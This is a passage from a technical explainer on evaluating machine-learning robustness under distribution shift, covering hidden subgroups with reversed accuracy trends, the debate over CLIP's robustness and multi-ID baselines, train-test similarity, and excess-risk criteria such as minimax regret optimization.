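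The lack of a linear trend between models' accuracy on the original and shifted test sets is weak evidence that the shifted set challenges a shortcut. Models also scatter away from a line on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, where the covariance of the noise explains most of the scatter. Preferring benchmarks without a linear trend is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but someone still has to find out why the trend is missing.

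### How an average hides a reversed trend

Even when a correlation still helps on average in realistic data from a new source, it may do harm on a group of examples. One could object that such a test set isn't misspecified, because a correlation that still helps there perhaps isn't spurious in any sense that matters. That is hard to dispute for the average case, but it doesn't account for the group that may be harmed.

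Suppose 75% of the shifted images show animals in their usual surroundings and 25% show them somewhere unusual. Better reference models do better on the usual images and worse on the unusual ones, because they have learned more about backgrounds:

| ID accuracy (%) | Usual surroundings (%) | Unusual surroundings (%) | All shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | 50 | 54.5 |
| 70 | 66 | 44 | 60.5 |
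| 80 | 76 | 38 | 66.5 |
| 90 | 86 | 32 | 72.5 |

Overall accuracy rises by 0.6 points for each ID point, which is the weighted average of the two slopes (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.6). The points lie exactly on a line, so a check of R² would find nothing wrong. Two new models, E and F, both have 80% ID accuracy:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, usual surroundings (%) | 72 | 80 |
| Accuracy, unusual surroundings (%) | 62 | 38 |
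| Accuracy, all shifted images (%) | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Effective robustness, usual surroundings | −4 | +4 |
| Effective robustness, unusual surroundings | **+24** | **0** |
| Effective robustness, all shifted images | +3 | +3 |

E has largely stopped relying on backgrounds, at some cost on ordinary images. F relies on them as much as any reference model with its ID accuracy and is simply better at the easy cases. The overall score can't tell them apart. (The example uses untransformed accuracies so that the scores average exactly. On the logit scale they would do so only roughly.)

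### Searching for the hidden subgroups

In this example the groups are known. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups without any labels for them, using a method they call OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data, and convert their ID accuracies to the probit scale.
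2. Record which models classify which OOD examples correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give every OOD example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

   correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

5. Keep the selected examples and measure the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The second term in step 4 keeps the total weight close to S. The researchers repeated the search for many sizes and treated a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversed trend. The table gives the largest reversed subset for each test set, with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

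| OOD test set | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation there | Rank correlation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | **+0.28** |
| VLCS (objects, new image collection) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
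| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife, new location) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (objects, sketches only) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | **+0.35** |

Only the chest X-rays have a reversed subset that covers more than half of the test set. Smaller subsets can have much stronger trends. For example, the correlation for 30,000 of the X-rays is −0.99. The results for PACS and hospital 5 are doubtful because the two kinds of correlation have opposite signs. A minority of models with extreme accuracies may produce the negative trend there, even though the ranking of the models gives a positive one.

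The size of a subset is also a poor guide to how many examples a shortcut affects, because correlation doesn't depend on how steep the trend is. Suppose accuracy on 5,000 images falls from 70% for the weakest model to 50% for the strongest. Adding 45,000 images that every model gets right makes the subset ten times larger. Accuracy then falls only from 97% to 95%, but the correlation between untransformed accuracies is the same. Some of the 55,000 X-rays could likewise be examples that the shortcut doesn't affect.

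In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75% of the new data. The correlations are consistent with this but don't establish it. With a correlation of −0.3 or −0.46 across hundreds of models, the best model on ID data may be anywhere in the ranking for the subset. On the 6% subset (PACS), models with higher ID accuracy tended to rank higher.

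### Could the reversed trends be chance?

Searching over subsets can produce a reversed trend by chance alone. Suppose 20 models guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so their results are unrelated to ID accuracy. If we keep the 500 questions on which success correlates most negatively with ID accuracy, the correlation between these models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the chosen questions will be about −0.97. Even with 1,000 models, it would be about −0.5. For a new set of models guessing on the same questions, the expected correlation is zero.

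Testing on new models therefore exposes this kind of chance result, and it is Salaudeen and colleagues' main safeguard. They ran the search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose between settings, and calculated the published correlations from the last 20%. Related models, such as a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, could still share quirks. In a further test, they kept whole families of architectures apart, for example by searching with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. For the chest X-rays, the strength of the trend changed but its direction didn't. Chance differences between models are therefore unlikely to explain the clearest results.

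Testing on held-out models leaves another problem, because the examples stay the same. Mania and Sra's comparison of ImageNet models showed that a weaker model is right on some images that a stronger one gets wrong. Collecting enough of these images will produce a reversed trend, in which stronger models score lower, and new models of the same kind will probably reproduce it. The trend is real for those images, but it may not come from a shortcut or apply to other images.

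Wrong labels can also cause low scores on a shifted test set. In a task with two classes, a model that recognises the true class 70% of the time scores 30% on mislabelled examples, and one that recognises it 90% of the time scores 10%. Better models therefore score worse on these examples, and the same is true of held-out models. This can happen in the chest X-ray, Camelyon17 and CivilComments tasks, which all have two classes.

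To rule out difficulty and label noise, Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with equally large sets of the examples that models most often misclassified. An example that nearly every model gets wrong can't contribute much to a trend in either direction. The difference was convincing for 5,000 chest X-rays, where the correlation was −0.98 for the selected examples, −0.40 for the hardest and +0.86 for a random choice. On VLCS, the correlation was −0.33 for the 800 selected examples and −0.23 for the 800 hardest, a difference smaller than either standard error (0.16 and 0.18). For 2,500 images from hospital 5, the rank correlation was +0.26 for the selected examples and −0.74 for the hardest. The comparison also misses mislabelled examples that weak models often get "right" by accident, so it can't rule out label errors completely.

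A visible feature shared by the selected examples would be better evidence for a shortcut. The X-ray subset has a larger share of patients with certain pleural conditions (68% against 61% in the full test set), and it also differs in sex, race and the presence of support devices. In Terra Incognita, the excluded images include bobcats centred in the frame in daylight, while the selected ones include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. These differences could plausibly point to a shortcut, but when the researchers had AI models describe how the selected images differed, the descriptions were inconsistent. The researchers also note that people may be unable to perceive some of the features that models use.

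### Planning the test around a named shortcut

An evaluator who suspects a particular shortcut can avoid most of these difficulties by naming it before looking at any results. They can then measure how well the shortcut alone predicts the label in the training data and the shifted data. If it works nearly as well in both, models won't score lower on the shifted data for using it, however large the raw gap or close the fit. In that case, the evaluator can look for other data or, as with the watermark, add the misleading cue to existing images.

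The named shortcut also defines the subgroups. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and models tend to use gender as a shortcut because the dataset contains very few blond men. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) divides such datasets into a majority group, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and a minority group, where it gives the wrong one. Each group needs its own reference line, and the report should give each group's accuracy, effective robustness and number of examples. The minority group is often small, and with 250 examples the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy near 50% is about 6 points either way. The minority group's reference line may also slope downwards, which changes what positive effective robustness means.

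If nobody knows what the shortcut might be, OODSelect can suggest candidates, which an evaluator should treat as hypotheses. The evaluator can test each one by running the search on half of the OOD examples, turning the result into a rule such as "infrared images of partly hidden animals", and applying the rule to the other half. If the hypothesis is right, the trend should reverse there too, on models that the search did not use. People should also check the labels of a sample of the selected examples. Running the same search on the ID test set is also useful, because if it finds equally large subsets with equally steep trends there, the shift probably does not cause them.

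## Comparing models trained on different data

ImageNet accuracy is in-distribution accuracy only for models trained on ImageNet. A single reference line based on ImageNet accuracy therefore uses in-distribution accuracy for those models but not for models trained on captioned web images, such as CLIP. This difference has led to a disagreement over whether CLIP is unusually robust.

CLIP has two neural networks, one that turns images into lists of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training with a contrastive loss makes the lists similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for an image and another image's caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a lion", one for each class, and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

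In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text. They compared it with ImageNet models on seven natural distribution shifts and found that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted test sets by up to 75%. They reasoned that a model that never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns that hold only there, but cautioned that CLIP's large, varied dataset or its use of captions could also explain the result.

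Part of CLIP's advantage can also come from the class names. One of the video test sets has the category "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet model's predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver" are counted as "person". CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Using each test set's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few test sets.

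### Separating the images from the captions

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their content, the training captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the contrastive loss. It ruled out the number of images because of the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a dataset stay on the same line.

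To test the captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. In 94% of cases this text contains the name of the class. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and text, and ordinary classifiers with the same kind of image network on the images and labels:

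| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CLIP, all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is about halfway between the two classifiers' accuracies. Compared with a classifier interpolated at the same accuracy, CLIP is 1.0 to 1.4 points worse on three shifted test sets and 2.2 points better on ObjectNet. Learning from captions therefore made little difference to robustness when the images were the same. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network made the model more accurate but no more robust than its accuracy predicted.

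In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the varied images and removed most of the language. They took a network trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images, without using the captions. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, while a CLIP model trained on all of YFCC-15M scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than ImageNet models.

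Changing the prompts sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses does. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training distribution mainly determines CLIP's robustness and that the other factors have little or no effect.

Later experiments suggest a somewhat larger role for captions. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained both CLIP models and classifiers on controlled mixtures of photographs, drawings and other styles. More varied mixtures made both kinds of model more robust, but CLIP consistently did better than the classifiers. They suggest that the richer information in captions may be responsible. Training data still look like the main cause of CLIP's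 robustness, but these results make it unlikely that captions have no effect.

### The choice of ID test set can reverse the result

Fang and colleagues measured robustness relative to the line for ImageNet models, with ImageNet as the ID test set. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of changing the ID test set. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set.

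YFCC has no class labels, so the test set was built by searching the images' tags for ImageNet class names. An image was kept only if its tags matched exactly one class, and 50 images were then set aside for each class that had at least 100. This gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes, and none of the images were used to train the models.

With ImageNet as the ID test set, the line for YFCC models lies above the line for ImageNet models except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models look more robust. With YFCC as the ID test set, the line for ImageNet models is mostly higher. In both cases, the models that look more robust were not trained on data from the ID test set's source.

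An invented example shows how this happens. Model G learned from source P and model H from source Q. Each is better on its own source, and they are equally accurate on the shifted test set. For simplicity, the reference line for each source has a slope of 1 on the logit scale and passes through the model trained on that source:

| | Model G (trained on P) | Model H (trained on Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on P (%) | 70 | 50 |
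| Accuracy on Q (%) | 50 | 70 |
| Accuracy on the shifted test set (%) | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Effective robustness, P as the ID test set | 0 | **+20.4** |
| Effective robustness, Q as the ID test set | **+20.4** | 0 |

A model trained on P that scores only 50% on P is weak, and the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 32.7% for it. H also scores 50% on P, but because P differs from its training data, not because H is weak. The line gives both models the same prediction, which is too low for H.

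### Predicting OOD accuracy from two ID scores

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use one ID test set for each training source. With x and y for a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, the expected OOD accuracy is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

and multi-ID effective robustness is the actual OOD accuracy minus this expectation:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

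On the logit scale, the reference models now lie near a plane instead of a line. In the example, w_x = w_y = 0.5 and b = −0.3 give an expected accuracy of 53.1% for both G and H, so both score zero.

Fitting the three parameters by least squares requires reference models that cover many combinations of the two ID accuracies. Shi and colleagues therefore trained models on fractions of each dataset, from 5% to 50%, and on mixtures of two datasets in various proportions. They compared ImageNet with YFCC using 103 models, and ImageNet with LAION using 107. From LAION, a much larger collection of captioned web images, they used a random sample of 15 million images.

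The second ID score makes OOD accuracy more predictable on every shifted test set, and on two of them it makes an enormous difference:

| Shifted test set | R² with ImageNet only (LAION comparison) | R² with both ID scores (LAION comparison) | R² with ImageNet only (YFCC comparison) | R² with both ID scores (YFCC comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | **0.216** | **0.982** | 0.879 | 0.965 |
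| ImageNet-Sketch | **0.281** | **0.937** | 0.928 | 0.945 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 0.903 | 0.936 |

ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor baseline for accuracy on ImageNet-R when the pool includes models trained on LAION (R² = 0.216). The average prediction error is 9.2 points, and it falls to 1.3 points when the prediction uses both in-distribution scores.

The differences between groups of models also nearly disappear. These are their average effective robustness scores over the four shifted test sets, in percentage points:

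| Training data | ImageNet as the only ID test set | Both ID test sets |
|---|---|---|
| **LAION comparison** | | |
| ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | **+5.96** | **0.00** |
| Mixtures of the two | +3.32 | +0.16 |
| **YFCC comparison** | | |
| ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| YFCC | **+2.59** | **+0.77** |
| Mixtures of the two | +0.73 | −0.03 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard image classifiers once the evaluation accounts for both in-distribution accuracies. They got a similar result with smaller images. On CIFAR-10.2, the average effective robustness of ImageNet models fell from 3.91 to 0.56 points when they added ImageNet accuracy to a baseline that had used only CIFAR-10 accuracy.

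The averages obscure some differences between test sets. The LAION models' score of zero is the average of +1.77 on ObjectNet, −1.10 on ImageNet-Sketch, and smaller negative scores on the other two test sets. YFCC models are about one point above the plane on three of the four test sets.

A stricter test uses models that played no part in the fit. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models that others had trained on the full LAION-400M collection of some 400 million images. These models' effective robustness on ImageNet-R is 39.80 points with ImageNet as the only ID test set and 7.49 with both ID test sets. On ImageNet-Sketch, it falls from 38.92 to −1.31. The second ID score therefore explains most of the apparent advantage, but the remaining 7.49 points on ImageNet-R are far more than the typical error of 1.3 points among the fitted models.

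The remainder has at least two possible explanations. The downloaded models learned from more than 25 times as many LAION images as any LAION model in the fit, so the plane may be extrapolating to accuracies that no reference model reached. Or training at that scale may help with ImageNet-R in a way the two ID scores don't capture. Reference models with higher accuracies would help decide between these explanations.

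### How a plane can hide a real difference

Scores near zero for two groups of models do not establish that the groups are equally robust. Suppose Q contains many drawings, the shifted test set consists of drawings, and H's accuracy there is 65.1% instead of 53.1%. G and H still have mirror-image ID accuracies, and H is now 12 points better on the shifted data. A plane with w_x = 0.205, w_y = 0.795 and b = −0.05 passes through both models:

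- For G, 0.205 × 0.847 + 0.795 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.124, which is an accuracy of 53.1%.
- For H, 0.205 × 0 + 0.795 × 0.847 − 0.05 = 0.624, which is an accuracy of 65.1%.

Both models again have a multi-ID effective robustness of zero. Whenever the two groups follow parallel lines on the logit scale and each group is better on its own source by a constant amount, some plane fits both groups exactly, however far apart their OOD accuracies are. This is because the difference between a model's two ID scores shows which data it was trained on, so it works almost like a group label in the regression.

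The models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION provide a real test, because this argument doesn't require them to lie on the plane. When Shi and colleagues fitted the plane without these models, it still predicted their OOD accuracies with average errors of 0.5 points on ImageNetV2, 1.6 on ImageNet-R, 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.9 on ObjectNet. The plane is thus a good summary of how OOD accuracy varies with the two ID scores, but it doesn't explain why. Adding LAION images to the training data improves a model's accuracy on LAION's test images and also exposes it to more drawings, and the regression can't separate these two effects.

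### Which models set the baseline

The scores also depend on which models the evaluator uses to fit the baseline. Taori and colleagues fitted it only to standard ImageNet models, then measured how far models trained on more data were from it. Shi and colleagues fitted it to all groups together. Least squares with an intercept makes the deviations across the pool average exactly zero on the logit scale, and so close to zero in percentage points. In a pooled fit, a group can average above the baseline only if others average below it. The ImageNet models scored −5.05 because adding LAION models and mixtures to the pool raised the baseline, not because the ImageNet models had become less robust than in earlier work.

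Pooling alone does not remove the difference between groups, though. The single-ID scores in the table also come from pooled fits, and they leave LAION models 11 points ahead of ImageNet models. The lead disappeared only when the prediction used the LAION score.

Whether CLIP's robustness advantage should vanish depends on the question. If a developer wants to know whether training on captions, as CLIP does, makes models more robust than ordinary classification, differences in data are a nuisance, and it would be unfair to judge a CLIP model by its accuracy on photographs from a source it never trained on. Accounting for both ID scores is fairer, and the near-zero results agree with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions contribute little to robustness when the images are the same.

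If the developer wants to know whether training on broader data makes models more robust, using a second ID score may remove the effect they are looking for. Broader data could improve accuracy on both LAION's test images and drawings, and comparing only models with equal LAION accuracy would hide part of the improvement on drawings. Similarly, a study of whether exercise prevents heart attacks would find a smaller benefit if it adjusted for blood pressure, because exercise helps partly by lowering blood pressure. For this question, it makes more sense to keep standard ImageNet models as the reference and measure how far the broader data raise a model above them.

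Crabbé and colleagues take this second approach. They mention Shi and colleagues' result but keep ImageNet as the starting point because they want to find out how models that cope well with shifts from ImageNet differ from those that don't. The two groups do not really contradict each other. CLIP models do much better on several shifted test sets than ImageNet models with equal ImageNet accuracy, and most of that advantage can be predicted from the CLIP models' accuracy on the kind of data they were trained on.

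The claim "CLIP is robust" is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference models and the ID test sets. A report can give both the ordinary and multi-ID scores and explain what each measures. The cleanest evidence about a training method is still an experiment like Fang and colleagues', in which the methods share the same images. Multi-ID scores are not meant for ranking models that share one training source. Shi and colleagues found that for LAION models on ImageNetV2, ranking by multi-ID effective robustness tended to run opposite to ranking by ordinary effective robustness with LAION as the ID test set (a rank correlation of −0.49).

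### When training data resemble the shifted test set

Both readings assume that the OOD test set is out-of-distribution for every model, which is doubtful for models trained on web-scale data. Most obviously, the training data may contain copies of the test images. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-duplicates of images from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the duplicates rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. They could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images, but duplicates seem unlikely to explain an advantage of tens of points.

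Training images can also be very similar to test images without being copies. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score only about 14%, so CLIP kept most of its lead.

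But the pruning left millions of other drawings in place, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues later removed the style altogether. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from artistic renditions, and kept 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They then trained CLIP on these and on other datasets of the same size, and tested the models on cleaned test sets:

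| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | **17.8** |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | **39.6** |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | **40.8** |

Replacing some of the training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. A large part of CLIP's robustness to drawings therefore comes from training on drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

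That conclusion fits renditions better than photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained only on photographs had about as much effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data, so drawings in the training data can't explain CLIP's advantage on these test sets. The greater variety of web photographs might explain it, but the experiment did not vary how diverse the photographs were.

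Nor does accuracy on a new style depend entirely on having seen that style. Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models on different mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches of classes that they had set aside:

| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9 |
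| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, infographics, paintings and quick drawings closed about two fifths of the gap between the first and last rows, even though the training data included none of the collection's sketches. Adding sketches of unrelated objects closed about another quarter of it. Variety in the training data thus gives a model some real ability to handle a new style, but training on that style gives it more.

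Training a model on sketches of only some of the possible classes can also lower its accuracy on sketches of the others. Accuracy on those other classes was 28.1%, slightly worse than with no training sketches at all. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learned to label any sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched. Quick drawings were harder still, with a model scoring 50.7% on classes whose quick drawings it had seen and 1.7% on the rest.

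Synthetic shifts have the same problem. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that many web images already have noise, blur or compression damage, so ImageNet-C no longer tests whether a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar corruptions. Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines.

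To check that these distortions are less familiar, Li and colleagues compared LAION with both test sets using FID, which measures the distance between the feature statistics of two image collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also do worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 broad classes, but this is weaker evidence, because a distortion can be hard without being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues chose the highest intensity of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess. The best models now match or outperform the best of the 19 people tested, so low accuracy on LAION-C does not necessarily mean that a model generalises worse than people.

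LAION-C is useful for testing models on strange images, but less useful for predicting their performance on images from a new hospital or camera, because robustness to synthetic shifts has been a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones.

### When the training data are secret

Multi-ID effective robustness requires an ID test set for each training source, so it can't be computed when a model's developer keeps the training data private. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's analysis of overlap with the test sets.

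Using a public dataset as a stand-in is risky, even if it produces a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* lists results for OpenAI's model and for an open version of the same size, trained on a similar number of LAION images:

| Test set | OpenAI's private data (%) | LAION-400M (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 62.9 |
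| ImageNetV2 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| ObjectNet | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4 | 21.6 |

The two models score within a point of each other on the first three test sets, but they differ by 7 points on sketches and 10 on ImageNet-A, with a different model ahead on each. An evaluator who assumed that OpenAI's data resembled LAION could easily mistake these gaps for differences in robustness.

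Test images made after the model's training data were collected are a better option. Their date is why Radford and colleagues could rule out copies of ObjectNet images in CLIP's training data. But newer images can still have familiar content, since a new sketch of a dog resembles old ones. Ideally, the test images should also be of a kind that was rare when the training data were collected. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing in CLIP's training data that looked like the handwritten digits in MNIST, and CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, less than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels.

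If the model's weights are public, its internal activations may offer a clue to whether it is robust. Crabbé and colleagues examined 16 robust CLIP image networks and found that most have outlier features, which are a few numbers in the network's output that are far larger than the rest. None of the non-robust models they examined had outlier features. These features are therefore a sign that a model may be robust to shifts from ImageNet, but their absence doesn't prove that it isn't, because some robust models lack them too. They also don't show whether the robustness came from seeing similar images in training.

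A developer with private data can hold out a test set from each major source, search for duplicates and similar styles, and publish the results without releasing the images. Until those results are published, an outside evaluator can still report the model's ImageNet and OOD accuracies and its distance above or below the line for standard ImageNet models. That distance fairly describes how the model compares with ImageNet models, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the training method, broader data or familiarity with the test images.

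## Estimating the best result achievable on the shifted data

Excess risk compares a model with the best result any model of a stated kind could achieve on the same data, so it shows how much room for improvement is left. Effective robustness can't show this because it compares a model with other models. If every reference model relies on the same shortcut, a model on the line fitted to them has zero effective robustness but may still make many avoidable mistakes.

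A model's risk is its expected loss, where the loss measures how bad a single prediction is. For a model f, a distribution P and a class of models F,

excess risk = R_P(f) − (lowest R_P(g) for any model g in F)

Many researchers call the excess risk "regret". If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and the excess risk is the best achievable accuracy minus the model's accuracy.

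Suppose a model has an error rate of 12% on images from hospital X, where the best possible model would have 10%. At hospital Y, the model has an error rate of 8%, and the best possible model would have 1%. The error rate is higher at X, but only 2 percentage points of it are avoidable, compared with 7 at Y. A developer looking for improvements should start with Y.

On a single test set, excess risk ranks models the same way raw loss does, because it subtracts the same minimum from every model's loss. The two measures can rank models differently only if the models have to work on several distributions.

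### Why worst-case loss favours the noisy distribution

Distributionally robust optimization, a popular approach to robust training, minimises a model's highest loss across several distributions that it might face. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) uses a small example to show how this can go wrong when one distribution is noisier than another.

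The task is to guess a number, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the true value. The true value is always 0.1 on the noiseless distribution, and 0 or 1 with equal probability on the noisy one. The only available guesses are 0.3 and 0.6. On the noisy distribution, for example, guessing 0.3 has an expected loss of (0.3² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.29.

| | Guess 0.3 | Guess 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
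| Loss, noiseless distribution | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Loss, noisy distribution | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.29 | **0.26** |
| Excess risk, noiseless distribution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Excess risk, noisy distribution | 0.03 | 0 |
| Worst-case excess risk | **0.03** | 0.21 |

By worst-case loss, 0.6 is a better guess than 0.3, even though its loss on the noiseless distribution is six times as high. The true value varies in the noisy distribution, which adds 0.25 to the loss of every guess and makes this distribution the worst case for both. The comparison therefore depends only on the difference of 0.03 there, though the difference on the noiseless distribution is 0.21. Subtracting the best achievable loss removes most of the noise and makes 0.3 the better guess.

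These excess risks compare each guess only with the other one. If the comparison class contains every possible number, the best guess is 0.1 on the noiseless distribution, with a loss of 0, and 0.5 on the noisy one, with a loss of 0.25. The worst-case excess risk then rises from 0.03 to 0.04 for the guess of 0.3, and from 0.21 to 0.25 for the guess of 0.6. The order is the same here, but the values depend on the comparison class.

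If the developer can also choose any number, minimising worst-case loss gives 0.5, which is the best possible fit for the noisy distribution alone. Minimising worst-case excess risk gives 0.3, halfway between the two means.

Agarwal and Zhang call the second approach minimax regret optimization and prove a general guarantee for it. If one model is nearly the best on every distribution, their method finds such a model, given enough data. The guarantee for minimising worst-case loss is weaker. Suppose the distributions have the same mean but variances ranging from 0.01 to 1. On the distribution with the lowest variance, minimax regret optimization guarantees a loss of at most about 0.01, whereas minimising worst-case loss guarantees only that it is at most about 1.

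The method needs no data from the shifted distributions, because it represents each one by giving some training examples more weight than others. It estimates the baseline for each distribution by finding the model that does best on the reweighted examples. Reweighting can represent a hospital with more elderly patients, as long as the training data include some, but not a hospital with a scanner that doesn't appear in those data. The error in the guarantee also grows with the largest weight, since a heavily reweighted sample depends on few examples. A scaled version of the method divides each distribution's excess risk by a factor that increases with its weights, which can give tighter guarantees for distributions close to the training data.

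### When a model nobody would choose sets the baseline

Minimising worst-case excess risk can also lead to a poor choice. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, there are three models, here called J, K and L, and two distributions. (In the original, L's loss on distribution 1 is slightly above 0.5, and the table uses 0.51.)

| | Model J | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, distribution 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
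| Loss, distribution 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case loss | 1.00 | 0.90 | **0.51** |
| Excess risk, distribution 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Excess risk, distribution 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Worst-case excess risk | 0.60 | **0.50** | 0.51 |

K has the lowest worst-case excess risk, by 0.01. But L is almost as good as K on distribution 1 and far better on distribution 2, so Agarwal and Zhang say L is arguably the right choice.

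J is perfect on distribution 1 and useless on distribution 2, so neither criterion selects it. But J still sets the baseline for distribution 1, and that baseline makes K and L both look bad there. Without J, the lowest loss on distribution 1 is K's 0.50:

| Without model J | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Excess risk, distribution 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Excess risk, distribution 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Worst-case excess risk | 0.50 | **0.01** |

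L now wins easily. Removing a model that nobody would have deployed reversed the choice between the other two, although neither changed.

This can happen whenever the best model for one distribution is bad on another, which Agarwal and Zhang suggest may be due to overfitting. One can check for this by computing the lowest worst-case excess risk of any model in the class. In the guessing example it is 0.03, so one guess comes close to both baselines. With J in the class it is 0.50, so no single model comes close to both. In that case, matching both baselines would take two separate models, so it is fairer to compare a single model with the best that any one model can do on both distributions.

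### What the comparison class may contain

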